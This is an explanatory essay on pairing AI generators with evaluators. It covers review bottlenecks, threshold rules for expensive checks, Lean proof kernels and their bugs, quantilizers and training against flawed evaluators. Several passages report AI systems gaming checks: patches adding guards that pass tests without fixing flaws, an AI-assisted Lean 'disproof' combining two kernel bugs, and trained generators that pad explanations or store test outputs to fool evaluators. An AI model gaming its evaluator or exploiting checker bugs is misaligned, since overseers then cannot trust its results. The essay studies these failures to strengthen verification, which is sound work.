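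More samples brought diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 programs per problem to 10,000 added 5.2 percentage points to the validation score, and going from 100,000 to a million added only 2.4. The researchers sped up sampling by changing the model's architecture, which let a smaller version write programs about 13 times as fast with almost the same solve rate. They also found that a better model could reach a given solve rate with exponentially fewer samples, and recommended improving the model as the way to limit the compute needed for sampling.

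Coding agents now mostly use their computation for longer attempts, in which an agent reads the codebase, edits it, runs the tests and uses the failures to revise its work. Mass sampling is still used in programming contests, where one olympiad system wrote 5,000 programs per subtask. Experiments on real software issues more often use about eight attempts, after which a person reviews one patch.

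That review is still necessary where mistakes are serious. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex security flaws in a single attempt, with repeated feedback from a validator, or by exploring freely. Across these conditions, both models had a low rate of complete fixes that left the program's other behavior unchanged. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a guard that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Automatic program repair had similar problems a decade earlier. The study is weak evidence about ordinary bugs, because it used six deliberately difficult flaws and two since-replaced models, but companies act on the same concern. Anthropic's Claude Security product requires a person to approve every patch it suggests, according to *Bringing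 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

### Reviewing answers to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a Gemini-based research agent, on all 700 that the site still listed as open. Experts could not have read an answer to every problem, so Aletheia's own verifier, which judges proofs written in ordinary language, filtered the answers first (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

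| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 5 |

Reviewers graded about 15 answers for each one that was correct as intended, and 40 for each apparently new one. To save the experts' time, a larger group of mathematicians, mostly from other specialities, first screened the answers and passed 27 candidates on to them. These first judgements were quick and sometimes unreliable.

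Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Some statements on the website contained copying errors or left out a condition, which made the problems too easy. More often, Aletheia chose a different meaning for an ambiguous term. In one case, it correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the website had copied accurately, but Erdős's own statement was flawed.

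The slowest step was finding out whether an answer was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts searched the literature. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that they had solved it. Feng and colleagues call their count an upper limit on novelty, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number at four. The team's experts thought that none of the five would have justified a research paper by itself.

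The evaluator's false acceptance rate therefore depends on the specification. Of the graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% solved the problem Erdős meant. A better proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers but none of the 50 that solved the wrong problem.

With a formal benchmark, people do some of their work before the generator runs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 open problems that an AI must prove or disprove in Lean, so no expert has to look for errors in failed proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), at a cost of at most about $10,200 each. People still have to check that each formal statement captures the intended question, but only once per problem, however many proofs the generator tries.

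### The backlog of software flaws

In the Erdős study, most of the reviewers' time went on answers that turned out to be useless. Review can also be the bottleneck when nearly every candidate is good, because each one still costs at least c<sub>h</sub>. Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software shows this. Claude models find candidate flaws, outside security firms try to reproduce them, and the people who maintain the software receive the confirmed ones. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard:

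| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but 31,590 were still awaiting review. The number reported includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without this independent review.

The number of fixes is in dispute. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis in which the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. By either count, at most about one reported flaw in eight had a patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November the number of candidates grew by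 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. Part of this gap is a delay, because patches take time. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

VulnCheck also counts 1,670 duplicates in the ledger and argues that the longer a flaw remains unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it. That may be true, but the duplicates are weak evidence for it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so these entries mainly show that the generator produced the same finding more than once.

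In October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that want them. Maintainers who join review the findings themselves, so the service shifts the work of review to them.

Maintainers may also apply a stricter standard. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and had not decided on the other nine. At most 44% of the 34 were vulnerabilities, compared with the 94% that the security firms confirmed. The two figures are not directly comparable because the firms counted any bug they judged real, even if it was already known or the maintainers were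 unlikely to fix it. Curl is also a single project, and other maintainers may have received better reports.

### When to call the expensive check

In the cases so far, systems send every candidate that passes a weak check to a strong check that uses more resources. A system can use the strong check less often by accepting some candidates on the weak check alone, if it can tell when the weak check is reliable. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems in which the weak check gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1, and the strong check is always right.

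Suppose first that the score is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The paper proves that the best rule then has two thresholds. The system rejects answers below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the expensive check.

The thresholds depend on the cost of the expensive check and the cost of each kind of error. Suppose the check costs $50, accepting a wrong answer costs $1,000, and rejecting a correct one costs $100. If the score w is the probability that an answer is correct, accepting the answer unchecked has an expected cost of $1,000 × (1 − w), which is below $50 when w is above 0.95. Rejecting it unchecked has an expected cost of $100 × w, which is below $50 when w is below 0.5. The system should therefore pay for the expensive check only when w is between 0.5 and 0.95.

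A cheap check that gives every answer a score equal to the generator's solve rate is perfectly calibrated, but it saves no money because it can't distinguish one answer from another. The savings come from scores near 0 or 1, and a crude generator makes scores near 1 hard to justify. With a solve rate of 50%, a score of w = 0.95 requires evidence that is 19 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. With a solve rate of 0.1%, the evidence must be about 19,000 times as likely. A cheap check is therefore useful mainly for rejecting candidates when the generator is crude.

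Real scores are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a method that adjusts the thresholds as it runs, based on the strong check's verdicts. It occasionally runs the strong check on a randomly chosen answer that it would otherwise have accepted or rejected on the score alone. Without these audits, a system that relied too much on the weak check might never correct its thresholds, because it would stop getting the verdicts that could show they were wrong.

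The user sets a limit α on the share of wrong answers accepted without the strong check, and a limit β on the share of correct answers rejected without it. The method keeps both shares within their limits, apart from a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate, even if the questions change or the weak check is poor. At 95% confidence, with one answer in ten audited, the proven margin is about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers and falls to one point only after nearly a million. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their 15% targets.

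Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time. The table shows results with α and β set to the same value.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the expensive check | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Error limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Error limits of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
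| Use only the cheap check | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the method used 46% fewer compute-heavy checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the scores were less decisive. The method solved 60% of them with 2 compute-heavy checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

The limit α applies to f, not to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With a solve rate of 0.1%, a system that just meets limits of 1% would accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one, as in the opening example. Keeping the wrong share of accepted answers to 1% would require an α about a thousand times lower, and confirming it would take a very large number of audits. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a system can meet it overall while accepting far too many wrong answers of one kind.

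## Machine-checked proofs as a near-exact evaluator

Kiyani and colleagues assume that the strong check is always right. Proof assistants come very close to this for mathematical proofs. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks every step. Most of the recent AI results use a proof assistant called Lean.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel checks that the result has the required type. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the kernel would reject it, because a proof of P would be where the statement requires a proof of Q.

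People and language models usually write shorter commands, which a component called the elaborator expands into these expressions. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". Errors by the elaborator or by the model that wrote the commands don't make the kernel's check less reliable, because the kernel examines only the finished expression.

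The kernel's false acceptance rate, f, is therefore close to zero. Its true acceptance rate, τ, is close to one, since a complete formal proof fails only if checking it takes too much time or memory. With f this low, a kernel is strict enough even for a generator that is right only once in a million tries, and no language model judge is close to that strict. When f is zero, false acceptances no longer limit the success rate, and more samples keep helping for as long as coverage grows.

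Machine checking makes the generator's task harder, because a checker can't evaluate a correct argument in ordinary language until someone has turned it into a complete formal proof.

### Proofs too long to read

In 2026, AI systems began to write complete formal proofs of some of the most famous results in mathematics. In September, Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and more than 13 million lines (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½, and it has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

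Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the proof. He explained that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. That would have been a good reason to doubt an ordinary manuscript, but it did not affect whether this proof was correct. A joint statement certified the proof the next day.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption was filling a gap in the proof. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Within five days, a rewrite had cut the proof to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length.

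The same check can expose a gap that a referee only suspects. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a claimed proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The referee did not look for an error, but thought one likely and advised formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui did this with AI agents and found that the last step depended on a claim left unproved in the manuscript.

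### Validity, meaning and value

A kernel determines whether a proof is valid. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates validity from whether the formal statement means what people intended and whether the result is worth having. A referee who follows a proof line by line has to understand what it is about, and so partly checks the statement too. Machine checking makes the line-by-line reading unnecessary, so someone has to check the statement deliberately.

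*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog, sets out four tests for AI-generated Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, applies them to Alpöge's proof. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library, and human experts review its definitions.

| Test | How the Riemann proof met it |
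|---|---|
| The Lean statement matches the informal one | Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent kernels accepted it |

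The first test can fail in ordinary ways. Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles because Lean checks only that it is meaningful.

This mistake is harmless in practice because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author also required a to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would correctly accept a trivial proof.

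Code can also prove a correct statement that isn't the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard had no reason to think that the rest would fail his tests, though people had not yet run them all.

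Such a case could easily mislead a reader who sees only that "the proof is checked in Lean". *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing AI-produced results, ranks a changed statement as worse than a missing proof, because readers would take the changed statement as an answer to the original question.

### How much there is to audit

Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a similar reduction for a theorem about Fourier series, with everything needed to understand the main theorems, beyond Mathlib itself, in 170 lines.

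But a short theorem statement may depend on definitions that nobody has reviewed. The August files contained 218 definitions of their own, supporting 38 theorem statements. For the result on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, they included their own definitions of Turing machines and NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard one, and few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to do this. OpenAI's records listed AI agents as the reviewers.

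One of the ten results was a counterexample to Alain Connes's conjecture that an algebra built from a certain kind of infinite group determines the group. Within a day, a critique claimed that the constructed groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others questioned whether the institution listed on it existed. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

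Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a doubt that reading the formal statement cannot settle, which seems too pessimistic. By their account, the statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, an accepted proof establishes that the groups have it, unless the kernel made an error. The other definitions leave more room for doubt. For example, the file defines property (T), which is also required, by testing a group only against representations in the group's own "universe", Lean's term for a level in its hierarchy of types. A specialist would have to decide whether that restriction matters.

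Even careful human projects have written formal statements that differed from what they intended. Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 a reader pointed out that c could differ from one packing to another, although the intended statement required a single constant for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of two quantifiers.

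Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully automate the comparison of a formal statement with an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was right. A language model can compare the two texts directly, but this reintroduces the errors of a model acting as judge. LeanTrail, a tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), limits these errors by using exact programs to trace what the code proves and asking a model only whether a short list of Lean statements matches those in the paper being formalized.

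Proved statements can often fail to match the intended claim. *Prove2Me* (2026) cites an audit in which an automated judge found only about 43% of them faithful. If that figure is right, the proof checker's precision for the intended claims was about 43%, even if every proof was valid. To address this, *Prove2Me* has people review a project's goal, definitions and main intermediate results before AI agents fill in the rest.

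The Riemann Hypothesis needed almost none of this work because experts had written and reviewed its statement years earlier. Buzzard gives two examples that need much more. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, known as sporadic groups. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

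That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. The classification is the statement that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and have no valid proof. If a loose definition let extra groups onto the list, the statement could still be true and might even be easier to prove.

### The Collatz "disproof" and the verified kernels

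The kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers published a fix one hour after the report.

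De Moura traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel dropped some arguments of certain nested definitions before checking them. Nanoda checked those arguments, but it didn't check a type name in expressions that extract one part of a structure. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted inside an argument that Lean's kernel dropped. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

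An ordinary proof could not trigger the kernel bug, because the elaborator would have caught the error first. Triggering it took metaprogramming, in which code bypasses the elaborator and passes a definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore had little effect on f for ordinary candidates, but it broke soundness, which has to hold for every possible candidate. De Moura rejected some people's suggestion to restrict metaprogramming, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

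Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Almost immediately afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further errors in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The lean4lean kernel shared the Collatz bug because its code for these definitions was ported from Lean's.

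Independent checkers give the most protection when a proof triggers a bug by accident, because it would have to trigger a different bug in each checker to pass them all. Kumar's disproof shows that a proof can also be designed to combine two bugs.

A more thorough remedy is to prove the checker correct. In October Lean began to ship con-leche, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A false statement, such as Lean's proposition `False`, has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

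This guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so an error in the kernel could in principle undermine the guarantee. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

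The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean returned no verdict on the Riemann proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that kind. Returning no verdict is the right way for such a checker to fail, because it loses some completeness but does not threaten soundness.

By December people had built 36 Lean checkers. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

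### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising, teaching and using its proof, and that formal verification cannot replace this process. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October manuscripts in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They object that the formal statement may be wrong, that the checker depends on other software that someone must also trust, and that a proof nobody can read is of little use.

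The objection about statements is sound, as the 38 mismatched cases illustrate. The objection about software is weaker than they suggest. The kernel's result does not depend on the language model's reasoning, which they include among the things a mathematician must trust. They cite manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over errors, but Buzzard reports that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. They also attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but de Moura found two unrelated bugs.

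DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false theorem in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it, since a contradiction implies every statement. Their logic is correct, but a library stores its proofs, so once someone fixes a kernel bug, anyone can run the repaired kernel over the whole library and see which proofs fail. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads. The danger is greatest while a bug is still unknown, so it is worth running several different kernels.

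A related criticism is that the formal proof may not match the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean code. One estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so the code proves a weaker estimate and does not confirm the paper's version.

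In a simpler test, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The chatbot was supposed to translate the argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

In both cases the checked theorem holds, whether or not the accompanying text is right. Bastounis and colleagues grant this, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". The check reliably settles whether the polynomial is ever negative, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, or reuse one of its intermediate estimates, still needs to check the text.

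The objection about usefulness is stronger. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit, verified or not, without the understanding that lets people apply its ideas elsewhere. Fukui agrees that mathematicians had not yet absorbed the Riemann proof. One early guide was 265 pages long and reduced the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

Still, a checked proof gives people something definite to study. They can shorten it and rerun the kernel after every change, which is how the compact version was produced. People explaining the proof also know that a complete argument exists, which readers of an unchecked manuscript do not.

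### An exact check and endless trivia

A proof checker gives no guidance on which theorems are worth proving. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a short script that produced and verified an equation involving the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function. Each complicated term equals 1, so the equation reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

The paper models mathematics as three nested sets. The largest contains all valid statements, which the proof checker can recognise. The valuable statements are an unknown subset of these, and the literature is a subset of the valuable ones, revealing some of them over time. A generator's output can therefore be false, trivial (valid but not valuable), or valuable.

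The crudest generator goes through every possible statement. If it asserts only those that an exact checker accepts, it never asserts a falsehood and eventually reaches every valuable statement. The paper proves that in some cases, no generator without the checker can reach every new valuable statement while asserting only valid ones.

But the generator also produces endless trivia, and the checker can't filter it out, because trivial statements are as valid as valuable ones. Information about which statements are valuable has to come from examples, such as those in the literature.

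The paper then bounds how much a generator can cover if it may produce only finitely many trivial statements. Suppose the literature will eventually record a share α of all valuable statements. In the hardest cases, such a generator can cover at most α/2 of the valuable statements, counting only those not yet in the literature when it produces them. It has to stay within the literature's share because it cannot distinguish valuable statements from trivial ones outside that share. In the worst case, half of that share appears in the literature before the generator produces it.

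A generator that is allowed to keep producing trivia can also cover everything outside the literature's share, so its limit is (1 − α) + α/2, or 1 − α/2. If α is 20%, allowing endless trivia raises the limit from 10% to 90%.

The trivial statements can become very rare. About √N of them among the first N is enough, which is 1,000 in the first million. But the generator must never stop producing statements that may turn out to be worthless.

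These theorems assume an unlimited run against a worst-case opponent, so they do not establish how much trivia a real system must produce within a given budget. They also leave out the computation needed to find valid proofs. Random generation is impractical even for a 20-character program, and the compact proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has more than 100,000 lines. An exhaustive generator would eventually reach that proof, but no physical computer could run for long enough.

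## Indifferent, trained and adversarial generators

A generator is indifferent if its errors are unrelated to the evaluator's weaknesses. An exhaustive generator is indifferent because it goes through its list in the same order whatever the evaluator accepts. A language model sampled with a fixed prompt is also indifferent if nobody has trained it against that evaluator or a similar one. A trained generator is one that somebody has adjusted using the evaluator's verdicts. An adversarial generator, which may be a person or a program, looks for wrong candidates that the evaluator will accept.

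Suppose an evaluator runs each program on 20 fixed inputs and accepts it if every output is right. Three generators each write a correct program 10% of the time. The indifferent generator's wrong programs have ordinary bugs, and one in 1,000 of them passes. The adversarial generator's wrong programs are all lookup tables that store the right outputs for the 20 inputs and return zero for everything else. Training has led the third generator to write the same kind of lookup table in a tenth of its wrong programs. The table below shows what happens to 10,000 programs from each generator.

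| Generator | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | False acceptance rate f | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Trained | 1,000 | about 900 | about 10% | about 53% |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 9,000 | 100% | 10% |

The evaluator and the solve rate are the same in every row. Measuring f on the indifferent generator's programs would give 0.1%. Testing a million more of them would make that figure more precise, but it would be almost no help in estimating f for the adversarial generator.

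The measured f is an average-case error rate, which weights each wrong candidate by how often one generator produces it. The worst-case error rate is the highest chance that the evaluator accepts any particular wrong candidate. If an evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, its worst-case rate is either 0 or 1. Here it is 1, because the stored table passes every time. An adversarial generator needs to find such a candidate only once and can then reuse the trick.

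The table holds the solve rate fixed, but training usually raises it along with f. Suppose training makes every accepted program 1,000 times as likely relative to every rejected one. The solve rate would then rise from 10% to 98%, and f from 0.1% to 50%. Precision would stay at 99%, because correct and wrong programs that pass become more likely by the same factor. But on a task the generator cannot solve, every attempt is wrong, so training would reward only false acceptances and raise them to half of all attempts.

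### What an indifferent generator guarantees

An indifferent generator gives some protection even if the evaluator is terrible. Let B be any set of bad answers, and let b be the chance that a single candidate belongs to it. Best-of-n returns one of its n candidates, so it can return an answer in B only if at least one candidate is in B. The chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances, or

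nb.

The bound holds however the evaluator scores the candidates, even if it puts the worst one first. If b is one in a million and n = 100, the system returns a bad answer at most once in 10,000 runs. At n = 1,000,000 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the risk. With that many independent draws and an evaluator that ranks bad answers highest, the system would return a bad answer 63% of the time.

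A system that keeps drawing candidates until the evaluator accepts one has a similar limit. If the evaluator accepts a share s of all candidates, the returned answer is bad with probability at most b/s.

The guarantee is useful only if bad answers are much rarer than correct ones. A generator with solve rate p needs about 3/p samples for 95% coverage, which makes the bound 3b/p, so a cruder generator weakens the guarantee. With p = 0.001, keeping the risk per task below 1 in 10,000 requires b to be below about 1 in 30 million. The risk also adds up over tasks. With b at one in a million, 10,000 tasks with 100 samples each could produce one bad answer on average.

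The same formula applies to a trained generator, but with the value of b after training, which may be far higher than before. Confirming that b is still below one in a million would take about three million new candidates, none of them bad, and a reliable way to recognise a bad one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a selection rule around this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. If the base distribution weights actions by how likely a person is to take them, the result is a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score.

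Picking from the top tenth makes each action there ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For a q-quantilizer the factor is 1/q, which is 100 when q is 0.01. The bound holds however harmful the actions are, even if nobody knows which ones are harmful.

With q = 1/n, a quantilizer has the same limit as best-of-n, since neither rule makes an answer more than n times as likely. But a 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth, whereas the winner of best-of-10 falls below the top tenth about 35% of the time. No rule with the same limit can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A rule that raised any answer above 1/q times its base probability would break the limit if all the harm came from that answer. The best a rule can do is raise the highest-scoring answers as far as the limit allows,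 which is what a quantilizer does.

The main objection to quantilizers is that the base distribution must be safe. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a 0.001-quantilizer guarantees nothing. This is a serious problem for the crudest generators, such as one that samples programs uniformly at random. A harmful program is then exactly as likely as a useful one of the same length, so a rule selective enough to find the useful one could just as easily pick the harmful one. Human behavior is a safer base, but a generator that imitates people well is no longer crude.

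MIRI lists two further weaknesses of quantilizers. They do badly in repeated games because the factors of 1/q can multiply across decisions. Six decisions in a row by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizers also do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Large harms and benefits may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms by 1/q without increasing the benefits as much.

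*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the method has the best guarantee. True performance is the written score plus a hidden part the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part can only do harm, and people demonstrating the task incur an average hidden loss of at most k. A q-quantilizer then has an expected hidden loss of at most k/q, so a 0.1-quantilizer has a better guarantee than plain imitation only if it raises the written score by more than 9k. If the hidden part can be good or bad without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

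Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. An agent trained on that score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising agents at the real aim in all three games. The 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. The learned agents only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the gap between theory and results.

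*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward readings are wrong in some states. The agent visits every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those with high readings. If 1,000 states have high readings and ten of those readings are false, it settles in a state with a false reading 1% of the time. An agent that chose the state with the highest reading could settle in a state with a false reading every time.

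The method is still mostly theoretical. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Training against a flawed evaluator

Measuring what training does to a generator requires an exact standard of quality for every answer, which is rarely available. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that has one. Small programs decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's actions, based on ten features such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote short explanations of the decisions. The true score, with a maximum of 1, measured how well the features cited in an explanation matched those that determined the decision.

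The researchers trained copies of the model against an exact evaluator and seven kinds of flawed evaluator. They also measured each evaluator's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations above the better one, with ties counting as half. Selection error can be measured without a trained model, but the table's figures come from an audit done after these training runs. The model's true score started at 0.73, and the table shows the true score after 150 training steps, averaged where there were two runs.

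| Evaluator used in training | Selection error | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.87 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Cannot tell some features apart | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Checks only that the necessary features are cited | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | 0.66 |
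| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.65 |

The last evaluator does not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. In one run, the evaluator's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor checking for unusual length would have missed the change.

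Random misreading did about as much damage but was easier to notice, because the evaluator's own score fell too. Padding produced a near-perfect score, which would look like success to anyone without the exact evaluator. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend that a flawed evaluator err towards underrating answers.

The evaluator that checked only the decision usually gave all eight attempts at a question the same score, because almost every explanation named the right decision. Training depends on differences between those scores, and in 137 of the 150 steps there were none.

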